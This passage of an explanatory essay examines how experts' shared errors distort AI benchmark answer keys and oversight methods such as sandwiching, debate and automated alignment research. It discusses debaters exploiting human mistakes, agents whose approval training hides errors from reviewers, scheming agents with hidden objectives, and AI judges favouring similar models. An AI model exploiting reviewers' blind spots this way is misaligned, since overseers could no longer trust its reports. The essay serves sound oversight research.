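An easier way to improve an answer key is to ask the experts to reconsider the questions that a strong system got "wrong". *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, solved 49 of the 50.

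The agent scored lower on the first marking because several more of its answers differed from the key. Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once these were corrected, the agent's answers matched. Its one remaining failure was a problem that asked for an equation to fit a given curve. No agent solved it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

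As with FrontierMath's unpublished problems, the specialists' mistakes were probably separate errors, so redoing the calculation had a good chance of exposing them.

The result of 49 out of 50 is also slightly uncertain. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, and two of the problems didn't fully specify their conventions. Chandra and colleagues allowed for the conventions the agents had chosen, which seems fair but means the answer key depended partly on the answers being marked.

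In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists re-examine questions from six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 faults they classified, 194 were in the question or the answer key, 95 were correct answers that the automatic marking had rejected, and 19 were mistakes by the AI model. In one case the key had the right formula, but an arithmetic mistake at the end gave −√2 instead of 2 − √2.

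Experts who recheck an answer key may be persuaded by a fluent argument for a different answer and decide that the key is wrong when it isn't. For four of the benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues' reviewers saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. On a problem about an exploding projectile, for example, the model GPT-5.6-Sol reasoned from the fragments' centre of mass in all four attempts. This is a standard method, but it needs an extra assumption because the fragments can land at different times, and a reviewer in a hurry could easily miss that.

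Many of the cases were hard to judge. When two reviewers classified the same case, they agreed only 71% of the time, and a third reviewer settled the rest.

Ansari and colleagues took more care with the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. They assigned a specialist to every selected question, regardless of the model's answer, and asked the specialists to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. CritPt's official solutions aren't public, so the specialists worked out their own. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% on CMT-Benchmark, and it scored 87.5% on the corrected part of CritPt.

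I therefore doubt that persuasion explains most of the increase across the six benchmarks. But each of these problems had only one reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools, so reviewers may have missed some wrong answers.

### The trouble with checking only disagreements

Rechecking can make a score less accurate even if the experts never make a mistake. Suppose a system takes the filtered test, gets 95% of the ordinary questions right and shares three-quarters of the misconceptions. Its answers match 5,251 correct keys and 643 wrong ones, so it scores 92.3%. It gets no credit for correctly answering the other 214 misconception questions. Counting those and leaving out the 643 matches with wrong keys, 85.6% of its answers are correct.

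The experts now recheck every question on which the system and the key disagree. They correct 214 wrong answers in the key, and the system's score rises to 95.6%. The key is more accurate, but the score is now ten points too high instead of seven, because nobody rechecked the 643 questions on which the system and the key gave the same wrong answer.

If the system also persuaded the experts to accept a fifth of its 276 mistakes on ordinary questions, its score would reach 96.5%, and the answer key would gain 55 errors.

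In discrepant resolution, medical researchers recheck only the cases where two tests disagree. The FDA tells manufacturers not to use this practice to estimate a test's accuracy. It knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy from the disagreements alone, even if the recheck is perfect. Researchers also have to check at least some of the cases where the tests agreed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, likewise reports that experts typically advise against discrepant resolution.

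Ansari and colleagues' results for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam have this weakness. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of the 202 questions in up to five attempts, and the reviewers removed 86 of those as faulty. That left 116 questions, and the model had already matched the answer key on 104 of them. It was likely to do well on those 104, and any wrong keys among them were still there.

Ansari and colleagues reply that the removed questions weren't simply ones the model couldn't do, because it often answered them correctly despite the faulty key. This is a good defence of removing the 86 questions, but it provides no evidence about the 104.

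Disagreements are still a very good place to look for wrong keys. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures whose validation images people have relabelled twice. Of the images on which all 66 classifiers in one group disagreed with the label, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. But correcting only these disputed images would miss about four-fifths of the wrong labels, and assuming they were typical would overestimate the error rate more than fivefold.

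Checking a random sample of undisputed questions would help. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that AI models flagged 363 of the 4,917 items in a test of word meanings, and human reviewers corrected 211 of those. It suggests also reviewing a random selection of unflagged items to estimate how many errors remain. But if the reviewers share the misconceptions behind the answer key, they will approve the wrong answers in this sample too, so someone has to settle the sampled questions by experiment, proof or some other outside check.

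The sample can be small if misconceptions are common. Suppose a test maker picks 30 questions at random from the filtered test and establishes the true answers. The system that is always right gets all 30. The system that copies the experts is right on 86.6% of the questions, so its chance of getting all 30 is 0.866³⁰, or about 1%. If only 1.4% of the keys were wrong, the test maker would need more than 200 questions to bring that chance down to 5%. The test maker has to keep whichever questions are drawn, because the ones that are easiest to settle may not be typical.

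### Catching contradictions

Fluri and colleagues proposed a way to find a system's mistakes without an answer key. Even if nobody knows the answers to two questions, people may know how the answers must be related. For example, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If a system's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

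Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do, by checking whether its ratings stayed the same when they rotated or mirrored the board. Neither change affects who is winning if there are no pawns and neither player can castle. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its rating by more than 0.5. Even an amateur can see that at least one of the two ratings in each of these cases must be badly wrong.

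Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Current models may do much better, but the method would work on them too.

A consistency check could expose the error about water. The difference between two acids' pKa values determines the equilibrium constant of the reaction between them. For methanol and water, the difference is 15.54 − 14.00 = 1.54, and 10^1.54 is about 35, in line with the 34.6 that Ballinger and Long measured. If water's pKa were 15.74, the constant would be 10^−0.20, or 0.63. A system's answers are therefore inconsistent if it gives 15.74 for water, 15.54 for methanol and 34.6 for the constant. But a system that gives 15.74, 15.54 and 0.63 passes the check even though its values for water and the constant are both wrong.

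Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that passing consistency checks doesn't show that a system is right. Improving a system's performance on one check may also not improve it on others. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, the rate of serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

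### Letting students play the experts

Researchers can't measure how much experts' shared errors distort a score unless they know the right answers. They could get around this by using less-trained people as the "experts", on questions whose answers are already known:

1. Choose questions that a proof, a measurement or a later outcome has settled.
2. Recruit people with some training in the subject, such as second-year students, and have them answer separately. Keep the questions on which they agree, and use their answers as the key.
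3. Score several AI systems against the students' key.
4. Score the same answers against the known key, and compare the results.

If the students agree on 200 questions and are wrong on 24 of them, a system that is always right scores 88% on their key. A system that shares their mistakes may score higher, and scoring it on the known key shows how much the students' key overrated it.

The question about the rare disease would suit this experiment. Two people picked at random from the 2014 hospital survey would agree on the wrong answer (95%) about 19% of the time and on the right answer (2%) about 5% of the time. An answer key based on their agreement would usually be wrong, and anyone who can do the arithmetic could show that it was wrong.

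Researchers could then add a student from a different course, collect the students' reasons, or choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, and see which remedy brings the scores closest to the real ones. They could also measure persuasion directly by showing the students the AI system's arguments and counting how often the students switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides some useful material for this in five datasets of questions on medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that the long-form solutions were correct or marked the specific errors in them. Researchers could use these notes to tell whether a student who rejects a solution has found the real flaw or fallen for a bad argument. However, less-trained people didn't build the answer keys. Experts checked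 these solutions too, so the datasets could reveal the students' shared errors but not the experts' own.

The experiment would probably understate how much a system gains from sharing the experts' errors. Textbooks warn against many common student mistakes, so AI systems have probably learned to avoid them. But textbooks often present experts' misconceptions as facts, so AI systems have probably learned those misconceptions. To allow for this, researchers could include a system trained to imitate the students, which would show how large the distortion can get.

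We couldn't use the students' error rate to estimate how often professors are wrong together, but the comparison of remedies is more likely to apply to professors. If asking for reasons exposed most of the students' shared errors and adding another validator exposed hardly any, a test maker with a limited budget would have some grounds for asking chemists for their reasons before hiring another chemist.

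## What do shared expert errors do to AI oversight and its experiments?

A sandwiching experiment succeeds when non-experts with an AI system's help reach the experts' answers, even where the experts are wrong. Suppose the non-experts take the filtered test from the earlier example, in which 13.5% of the keys are wrong, and match the key on 95% of the questions. If all the mismatches are mistakes on questions where the key is right, only 81.5% of their answers are correct. If all the mismatches are correct answers on questions where the key contains a misconception, 91.5% are correct.

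Researchers run these experiments to choose an oversight method, and shared expert errors can lead them to choose a worse one. Suppose one group has the system derive each answer from basic chemistry, while another asks it what most textbooks say. Neither group is allowed to read anything the experts have written, but the system has read much of it. If the groups do equally well on everything except the pKa of water, organic chemists will prefer the group that asked about textbooks. But that group's method is useless on questions no textbook covers, which are the ones researchers need a method for.

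### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model, then a different 100 on their own. One group worked on MMLU, whose questions come largely from practice exams, many of them in specialist subjects. The other worked on QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the whole story.

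| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method of prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Participant with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four participants with model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

Each of the two groups began with five people, but Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer from each. Those two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, so they weren't the non-experts the experiment needed. The remaining sample of eight is tiny, though everyone in it scored above 71% with the model's help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question but apparently learned little from it, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

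Shared expert errors matter more on MMLU than on QuALITY. Anyone can check a QuALITY key by reading the story, but an MMLU key depends on what the question writers believed about the subject. When the combined vote of the four model-assisted participants reached the maximum confidence of 99% on an MMLU question, it matched the key only 81% of the time. Faults in the key may explain some of those mismatches, but Bowman and colleagues also saw participants accept false claims that the model made confidently.

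The participants' notes show that they came to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some checked for contradictions by asking about each answer option in a new conversation. This can reveal uncertainty in a model's answers, but a model that has firmly learned 15.74 will probably repeat it in every conversation.

### Did the participants check anything?

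Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts to find where the gains came from. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they didn't consult the model at all. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. If cross-examining the model helped, longer conversations might have produced better answers.

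Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Some arithmetic, with numbers picked to fit, shows how much this could explain:

- A participant knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, the participant is right on 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57% of the questions.
- The model is right on 77% of the questions the participant knows and 57% of the others. Alone, it is right on 0.43 × 0.77 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 66%.
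- Together they are right on 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%.

These match the first three MMLU figures in the table, even though this participant never examines any of the model's arguments. The gain also vanishes as models improve, because once the model knows everything the participant knows, the pair does exactly as well as the model alone.

The transcripts don't prove this happened, since people probably send more messages when a question is hard. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and answer accuracy. Participants there could seldom rely on prior knowledge because they hadn't read the stories. They asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the text, so their gains more likely came from real checking.

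Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies in which each question had two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, so most people couldn't do much better than guess.

In the preliminary study, 192 people each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a short argument by the model for each of the two answers. In the main study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

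| Study | Model alone | People with the model | People with the model and the extra aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 people, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| 106 people, GPT-4 | 75% | 74% | 73% |

In both studies, participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer the model gave. Among the first 67 people to finish the main study, those with the research questions did slightly worse than those without. That difference disappeared in the remaining 39, so it may have been chance.

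The 20 minutes of research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many participants treated finding no evidence against the answer as support for it. One, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

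The experts who checked the materials knew the right answers, and participants who kept searching had some chance of finding evidence for those answers. They would lose this advantage on a question where experts share a misconception. Textbooks and websites would mostly repeat the mistake, so 20 minutes of research would make the wrong answer look even more convincing. The experiment would then record a success, because the experts' answer key would contain the same mistake.

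These results are for simple methods, and Recchia and colleagues say they are weak evidence about more elaborate ones, such as a debate over several rounds. But when they wrote, they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any other method than by simply hearing a leading model argue for the answer it had chosen.

### Debate and its human judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because when one debater makes a large claim, the other can demand the reasons for it and attack the weakest, and so on until the dispute is small enough for the judge to assess. Supporters hope that a false claim will always have a weak point and that a capable opponent will find it.

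An error that experts share about one narrow question can decide a whole debate between AI systems. Suppose one system argues, correctly, that water is a stronger acid than methanol. Its opponent narrows the dispute to whether water's pKa is 14.00 or 15.74 and asks an organic chemist. The chemist says 15.74, which would make water the weaker acid, so the system that was right loses. Asking five organic chemists would probably give the same result.

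Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, who helped propose debate in 2018, has described a way to allow for such mistakes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Irving calls the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice tries to establish a statement, Bob tries to stop her, and Bob gets an extra power:

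1. Bob picks a set of questions on which to overrule the human answer.
2. The set can't be too large. If μ is the distribution from which questions come, a question drawn from μ must fall in Bob's set with probability at most ε.
3. If the debate reaches a question in the set, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other.
4. On every other question, the human's answer stands.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on a single human answer, Bob can overrule it and she loses, even if the answer was right. But if she has 101 separate arguments, each sufficient alone and resting on a different question, Bob can't block them all. Irving concludes that, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument that survives errors in any ε-fraction of the answers.

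This protects the judge because Bob can choose the questions on which people are wrong. If Alice could establish a false statement only by relying on human mistakes, Bob would correct those mistakes and win. The mistakes can be slips or misconceptions, since ε measures only how many answers are wrong. But a true statement also fails if its support rests on too few answers, so the method gains safety by leaving more questions undecided. If people were wrong on 10% of questions, as in the earlier example with four options, Bob could overrule one answer in ten and Alice could establish very little.

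### Which questions does ε count?

Irving points out that ε means little until someone specifies the distribution of questions. It could be the questions people normally receive or the questions debaters put to the judge after training to win, and the two distributions could be very different.

Suppose chemists are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet. Debaters who gain from human mistakes may learn to ask mostly questions from that 1%. The chemists' good record on normal questions then doesn't show that they are reliable in the debate. If Bob's allowance is also measured on normal questions, he may be able to overrule nearly every answer the judge gives, which would stop Alice from proving anything.

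Researchers could instead measure ε on the questions that come up in debates, which they can collect by watching the trained systems. They would still have to assume that people are rarely wrong on those questions, even though people have less experience with them.

Bob also can't write a list covering every possible question. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, called Cliff, whether to overrule each answer. Researchers can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many answers. Because Cliff starts afresh each time, it can't change its policy halfway through to suit the argument. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

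In the comments on Irving's essay, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many questions in a debate have no ground truth to compare with the human answers. Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's power to overrule the judge. For example, if the judge always knew whether a given computer program would eventually stop, Bob could still overrule the judge on every program relevant to a dispute, because those programs are a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice would then have to prove the result without the judge's help.

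Irving offered two ways to choose ε. If people answer more accurately with more time, larger teams and more expertise, researchers who know the distribution of questions can compare ordinary answers with these more accurate ones to estimate how often the ordinary ones are wrong. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this second approach "isn't amazing".

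Comparing low-effort answers with high-effort ones will find slips, but it can miss errors that both share. It can also greatly underestimate the rate of slips, as Epoch AI's second reviews of FrontierMath did. Setting ε to the error rate the system can tolerate doesn't estimate how often people are wrong. If they are wrong more often than ε allows, Irving's guarantee no longer applies, and nothing in the debate will reveal this. Dai's objection therefore stands for misconception questions, unless someone can settle a sample of them without relying on human judgement.

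Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple, because tired people make fairly random mistakes while manipulated people make predictable ones. Debaters may be able to create errors as well as find them, and ε would then also depend on how persuasive the debaters are.

### Safety research that convinces its reviewers

Some AI developers hope AI agents will do much of the research on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Each generation of agents would help establish that the next one is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, argue that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

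The assessment they have in mind is the probability that the next agent isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't measure this directly, because that would mean giving the agent a chance to cause a disaster. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well the results predict behaviour in more dangerous situations.

Human judgement about whether an AI system is safe may be systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. Experiments eventually corrected them, but an AI developer that wrongly believes its new system is safe may release it before any experiment exposes the mistake.

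Training agents on human approval would make the remaining mistakes harder to see. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 kinds of error, and reviewers notice 80 of them. Training removes those 80 because reviewers mark them down. The next batch of reports contains only the other 20, and the reviewers find nothing wrong. An agreement filter has much the same effect on a test. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make some mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent running a test for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the AI system being tested. Reviewers may not think to look for such mistakes.

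Bowkis and colleagues' argument about correlated evidence holds even if all the reviewers' judgements are right. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that an agent isn't scheming, and each alone doubles the odds that it isn't. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would give odds of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to one, or about a 0.1% chance that the agent is scheming. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and a careful reader of all ten still gives that theory a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming is back at 50%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, some 50 times higher than if the papers were independent. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 5%.

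Every paper in this example could be correct within its scope and state clearly that it relies on the theory. The mistake comes from multiplying the odds as though the papers were independent, so training reviewers to assess individual papers better wouldn't fix it. Conversely, a perfect method of combining evidence wouldn't help if reviewers had misjudged what each experiment meant.

Bowkis and colleagues think that debate, in its present form, doesn't solve this. Debate breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every step holds, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in ways nobody fully knows. Agents could make the dependence worse, because many share the same weights and training data, and because they can produce more papers than anyone can keep track of. This is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't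 measure whether AI-written research is more correlated than human research.

The problem is smaller where researchers can measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures, including on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), hopes that agents can do a great deal of this more measurable work first, and that it will help people automate the conceptual research safely. He thinks there is "a real shot" at this but accepts that it could fail. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that people still have to judge what a better benchmark score implies about a much more capable system.

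### When researchers' preferences are the only key

Deciding which research to do is one task without an outside check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It used human judgement as the ground truth because nothing else was available.

Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The transcripts show that some disagreements came from misreading, but the most common cause was differing expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work in new settings.

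To get a more reliable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident in both scores and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, each labeled with one researcher's preference. They estimated human agreement at 77% by comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance.

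The result shows that models were poor at predicting these researchers' preferences, but it is less clear whether they were worse than the researchers at recognizing good research. If the label picks out the better proposal in 70% of pairs, a perfect judge would score 70% and appear worse than the researchers. Nobody knows the real percentage. Among the pairs where a comparison was possible, a majority of the other researchers' scores supported the label in 63 and opposed it in 16, so a model that always agreed with that majority would be marked wrong on those 16.

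The estimated 77% also doesn't measure how often researchers are right. All ten came through a single fellowship programme or research centre, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their views may not be representative. If people in these circles overrate a fashionable technique, they will agree with each other, and a model that rates it lower will score worse. Selecting the most confident judgements may strengthen this effect, because people tend to be more confident in popular answers, as Koriat found with general-knowledge questions.

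Carrying out the proposals would be a better test, but it would take about 17 to 33 person-years, because the 92 pairs draw on 50 proposals, each for a four-month project by one or two people. Researchers would then have to judge which results mattered most, and they could share a blind spot about that too.

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum, questioned the comparison on other grounds. One, commenting on *TASTE*, pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. Someone replying on behalf of the study agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which isn't long enough for a considered opinion.

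We can detect some of the models' errors without trusting the labels. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Since the order has nothing to do with quality, this is an error whichever proposal is better.

### Can AI evaluators widen the panel?

AI models are appealing additions to a panel of experts because they are cheap and have been trained on a wider range of text than any person has read. How much they add depends on how often they make the same mistakes as the experts and as each other.

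*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using AI judges from several companies is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, as Kohli's results with nine AI judges also suggested.

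Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so they used a measure that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, instead of only its final answer.

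By this measure, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed.

*TASTE* offers more recent evidence that models from different companies can share a bias. Baig and colleagues instructed the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models gave this a lot of weight anyway. When the researchers hid the question, five leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot improved by an average of 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if those five models had formed a panel, their agreement would partly have reflected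 this shared bias.

Models have already caught mistakes that people missed, including errors in FrontierMath's problems and in physicists' own solutions. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will overlook AI mistakes because those mistakes are so unlike human ones, but the same difference can make a model useful for checking people's work. Goel and colleagues found that when a weaker model's answers helped train a stronger one, the gains depended heavily on the two models having different knowledge.

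On the filtered test, a model that shares three-quarters of the experts' misconceptions disagrees with 214 of the 857 wrong keys, which gives the test maker a reason to recheck them. If three such models had each learned an independent selection of the misconceptions, at least one of them would disagree with 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the wrong keys, or about 495. If all three had learned the same selection, they would disagree with the same 214, so the two extra models would flag no additional wrong keys.

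Objections are useful only if someone follows them up with a calculation or an experiment. If the test maker lets the models vote instead, the majority can outvote the one that is right. An AI judge that has learned 15.74 from the textbooks will mark down a system that answers 14.00, and a panel of such judges from three companies may do so unanimously.
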